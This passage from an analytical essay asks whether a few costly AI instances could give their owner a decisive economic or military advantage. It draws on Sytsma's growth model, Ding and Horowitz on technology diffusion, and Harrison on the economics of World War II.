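When hardware is scarce, the leader can't deploy more AI without building more data centres, so reinvestment becomes the important part of the loop. If investment responds quickly, the gaps widen when

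βμ > λₓ(λ_h + μ)

where μ is how strongly higher income turns into new hardware. Take λₓ and λ_h as −0.2 again. If μ is 0.1, which corresponds to putting an extra 10% of national output into AI hardware every year, β only has to exceed 0.2. If μ is 0.01, or 1% of output, β has to exceed 3.8, and the highest value Sytsma considers is 1. So this route takes something like wartime mobilisation, paid for by an economy that already earns a great deal from AI.

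The gaps also widen if λₓ is positive, meaning that better AI helps build even better AI faster than the follower can catch up.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The results after 20 years, averaged over all the runs, were:

| Outcome | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The lead fades | 21% |
| The lead keeps growing but is less than 100-fold | 28% |
| The leader's income is at least 100 times the follower's | 51% |

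A longer head start made the final gap larger but hardly changed the share of runs in which the lead faded. Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive λₓ. Reinvestment in hardware drove 80 of the other 82, and learning from use drove two.

The 51% is the share of runs that produced a 100-fold gap, not the probability of one. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so about 2,500 of the runs must have had a positive value, which makes AI progress self-reinforcing, and about 1,500 a negative one. On those numbers, the gap appeared in roughly 78% of the runs with a positive value and only 5% of the rest. The 51% therefore depends mostly on whether AI speeds up its own development by enough, which the model takes as an input.

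The process is also slow, which gives the follower time to react. In a shorter article, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it. Sytsma also tested a package of measures that slow the leader's research and limit its hardware, starting when the leader was five times richer. At medium strength, the package prevented a 100-fold gap in about two thirds of the cases without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6% of the cases with it.

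### A few instances in the same model

Sytsma doesn't discuss scarce instances, but the model's production formula makes it easy to include them. The effective workforce is proportional to

1 + ηa

where *a* is the number of AI workers per human worker and η is the productivity of each one compared with a person. For human-level AI, η is about 1. In an economy with 170 million workers, roughly the size of America's, 17 million human-equivalents add 10% to the workforce. The 700 that remain after a 10,000-fold penalty add 0.0004%.

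With so little deployment, the leader learns almost nothing from use and earns no extra income to spend on hardware. The few instances could still improve *x* by discovering something every worker can use. But unless AI progress is self-reinforcing, the follower gradually copies the discovery and the lead fades.

These results depend on heavy simplifications. The model has only two economies, with no allies or third parties, and both produce a single good. AI can replace a person in any job and always does what its operators want. No data exist for β or ρ, so Sytsma tested the full range from 0 to 1 for each. Sytsma therefore describes the results as "structural dynamics rather than calibrated forecasts".

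A large income gap also doesn't necessarily bring the power to give orders, as Sytsma says explicitly. The American economy is already about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States can't dictate what North Korea does. Mass deployment may be necessary for a decisive strategic advantage but not sufficient.

### Ding on how great powers rise

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding makes a historical version of the same argument in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which is about general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that many industries can use. According to Wellisz's review, *Tomorrow's Electricity* (2024), the book's central claim is that countries rise by adopting these technologies across many sectors, and that dominating a few leading industries matters much less.

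For example, in an interview about the Industrial Revolution, ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machinery and mechanisation gradually spread through its whole economy. He gives this more credit than cotton textiles, the fast-growing new industry that people tend to concentrate on.

From 1794, France's École Polytechnique gave a small elite probably the best mathematical training available to engineers anywhere, but Britain had many more mechanics who could build, adapt and repair machines. A few top-expert AI instances would resemble the French elite, and a million competent ones would resemble the British mechanics.

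The comparison has limits. Ding is explaining productivity over decades, and there have been only a few industrial revolutions to learn from. Britain's lead made it very rich and helped it run the largest empire in history, but it still couldn't dictate terms to Europe's other great powers.

### Horowitz on who can use a military invention

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz, another political scientist, looks at armed forces instead of economies. He argues that adopting a military innovation takes both money and organisational change, such as promoting different people or giving up an old idea of how to fight. Expensive innovations favour rich states, while cheap ones that require a lot of change can favour newcomers, who have fewer established habits.

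Aircraft carriers were demanding in both ways. Britain commissioned the first carrier with a full-length flat deck, HMS *Argus*, in 1918. But for most of the next two decades the air force controlled the navy's aircraft, and Britain fell behind the United States and Japan in using carriers as the main striking force of a fleet. The United States then outbuilt every other country, commissioning 17 large *Essex*-class carriers by the end of the Second World War. The Soviet Union never built a comparable carrier force, although it knew what carriers could do.

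Under Horowitz's theory, the owner of a few very expensive instances would have some advantage, because the price would keep most rivals out for a while and a planning staff of ten instances wouldn't require much reorganisation. But if the instances invented the equivalent of the aircraft carrier, the owner would still need the money to build a fleet and a navy willing to change. A rival with more money and a more adaptable navy could end up with most of the benefit, as Britain's rivals did with the carrier.

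### Winning before scale counts

All of these arguments depend on the contest lasting long enough for factories to produce the drones, for income to be turned into data centres, and for an army to learn how to use its new weapons. Perhaps a few instances could plan something so quick and well aimed that it ended the contest before then.

The Second World War gives this reply some support. In *The economics of World War II*, Harrison (1998) argues that surprise, speed and military skill let Germany and Japan inflict huge defeats on an economically stronger group of enemies until late 1941 or 1942, but that economic size mattered more after that. American output in 1944 was nearly double its 1938 level, and between 1942 and 1944 the Allies produced about five times as many tanks as the Axis.

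Mark Harrison thinks the Axis failed to win quickly mainly because of military failure, and that economic weakness mattered less at that stage. In a later study, Harrison (2014) writes that the richer countries "needed time to make superior resources count". Harrison (2023) similarly finds in *Economic Warfare* that attacks on an enemy's economy work slowly and belong to wars of attrition.

But the countries that won quickly were large. Excluding colonies, Britain and France together had only about half the population and 70% of the output of Germany, Italy and Japan. Harrison remarks that Germany and Japan wouldn't have started the war if they had been poor farming countries the size of Liechtenstein. A company with ten brilliant military planners and no army would be in roughly the same position as such a country.

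To win quickly, then, the owner would already need the necessary forces or access, because any plan that began with building a new kind of weapon would give rivals time to use their own scale. The instances would also have to find an opportunity that much larger staffs had missed.

The action would have to remove the enemy's ability to recover as well as its current forces. Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor sank or damaged eight battleships in one morning. It missed the American carriers, which were at sea, and left the fuel tanks and most of the repair yards intact. It did nothing to the mainland shipyards that were already building the next fleet.

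A quick attack would have to defeat every rival that could keep fighting alone. Germany defeated France in six weeks, but Britain kept fighting, and by the end of 1941 Germany was also at war with the Soviet Union and the United States. Today those rivals include every country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike and retaliate long before economic size mattered.

The owner would then have to keep what it had won. According to Harrison, incomes fell wherever the Axis conquered, and extracting resources from the conquered territory became harder. Governing several hostile countries takes an enormous number of officials and police, whether human or AI. But Pimpale's test requires only stopping rivals' progress, which might take only inspectors at chip factories and large data centres, provided the defeated governments could no longer resist.

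In the most plausible version, a few instances find an opportunity, the owner's existing forces exploit it, and the owner maintains its advantage until prices fall enough for it to run millions of copies for inspection and policing. With a 10,000-fold cost penalty and prices falling tenfold a year, the wait would be about four years.
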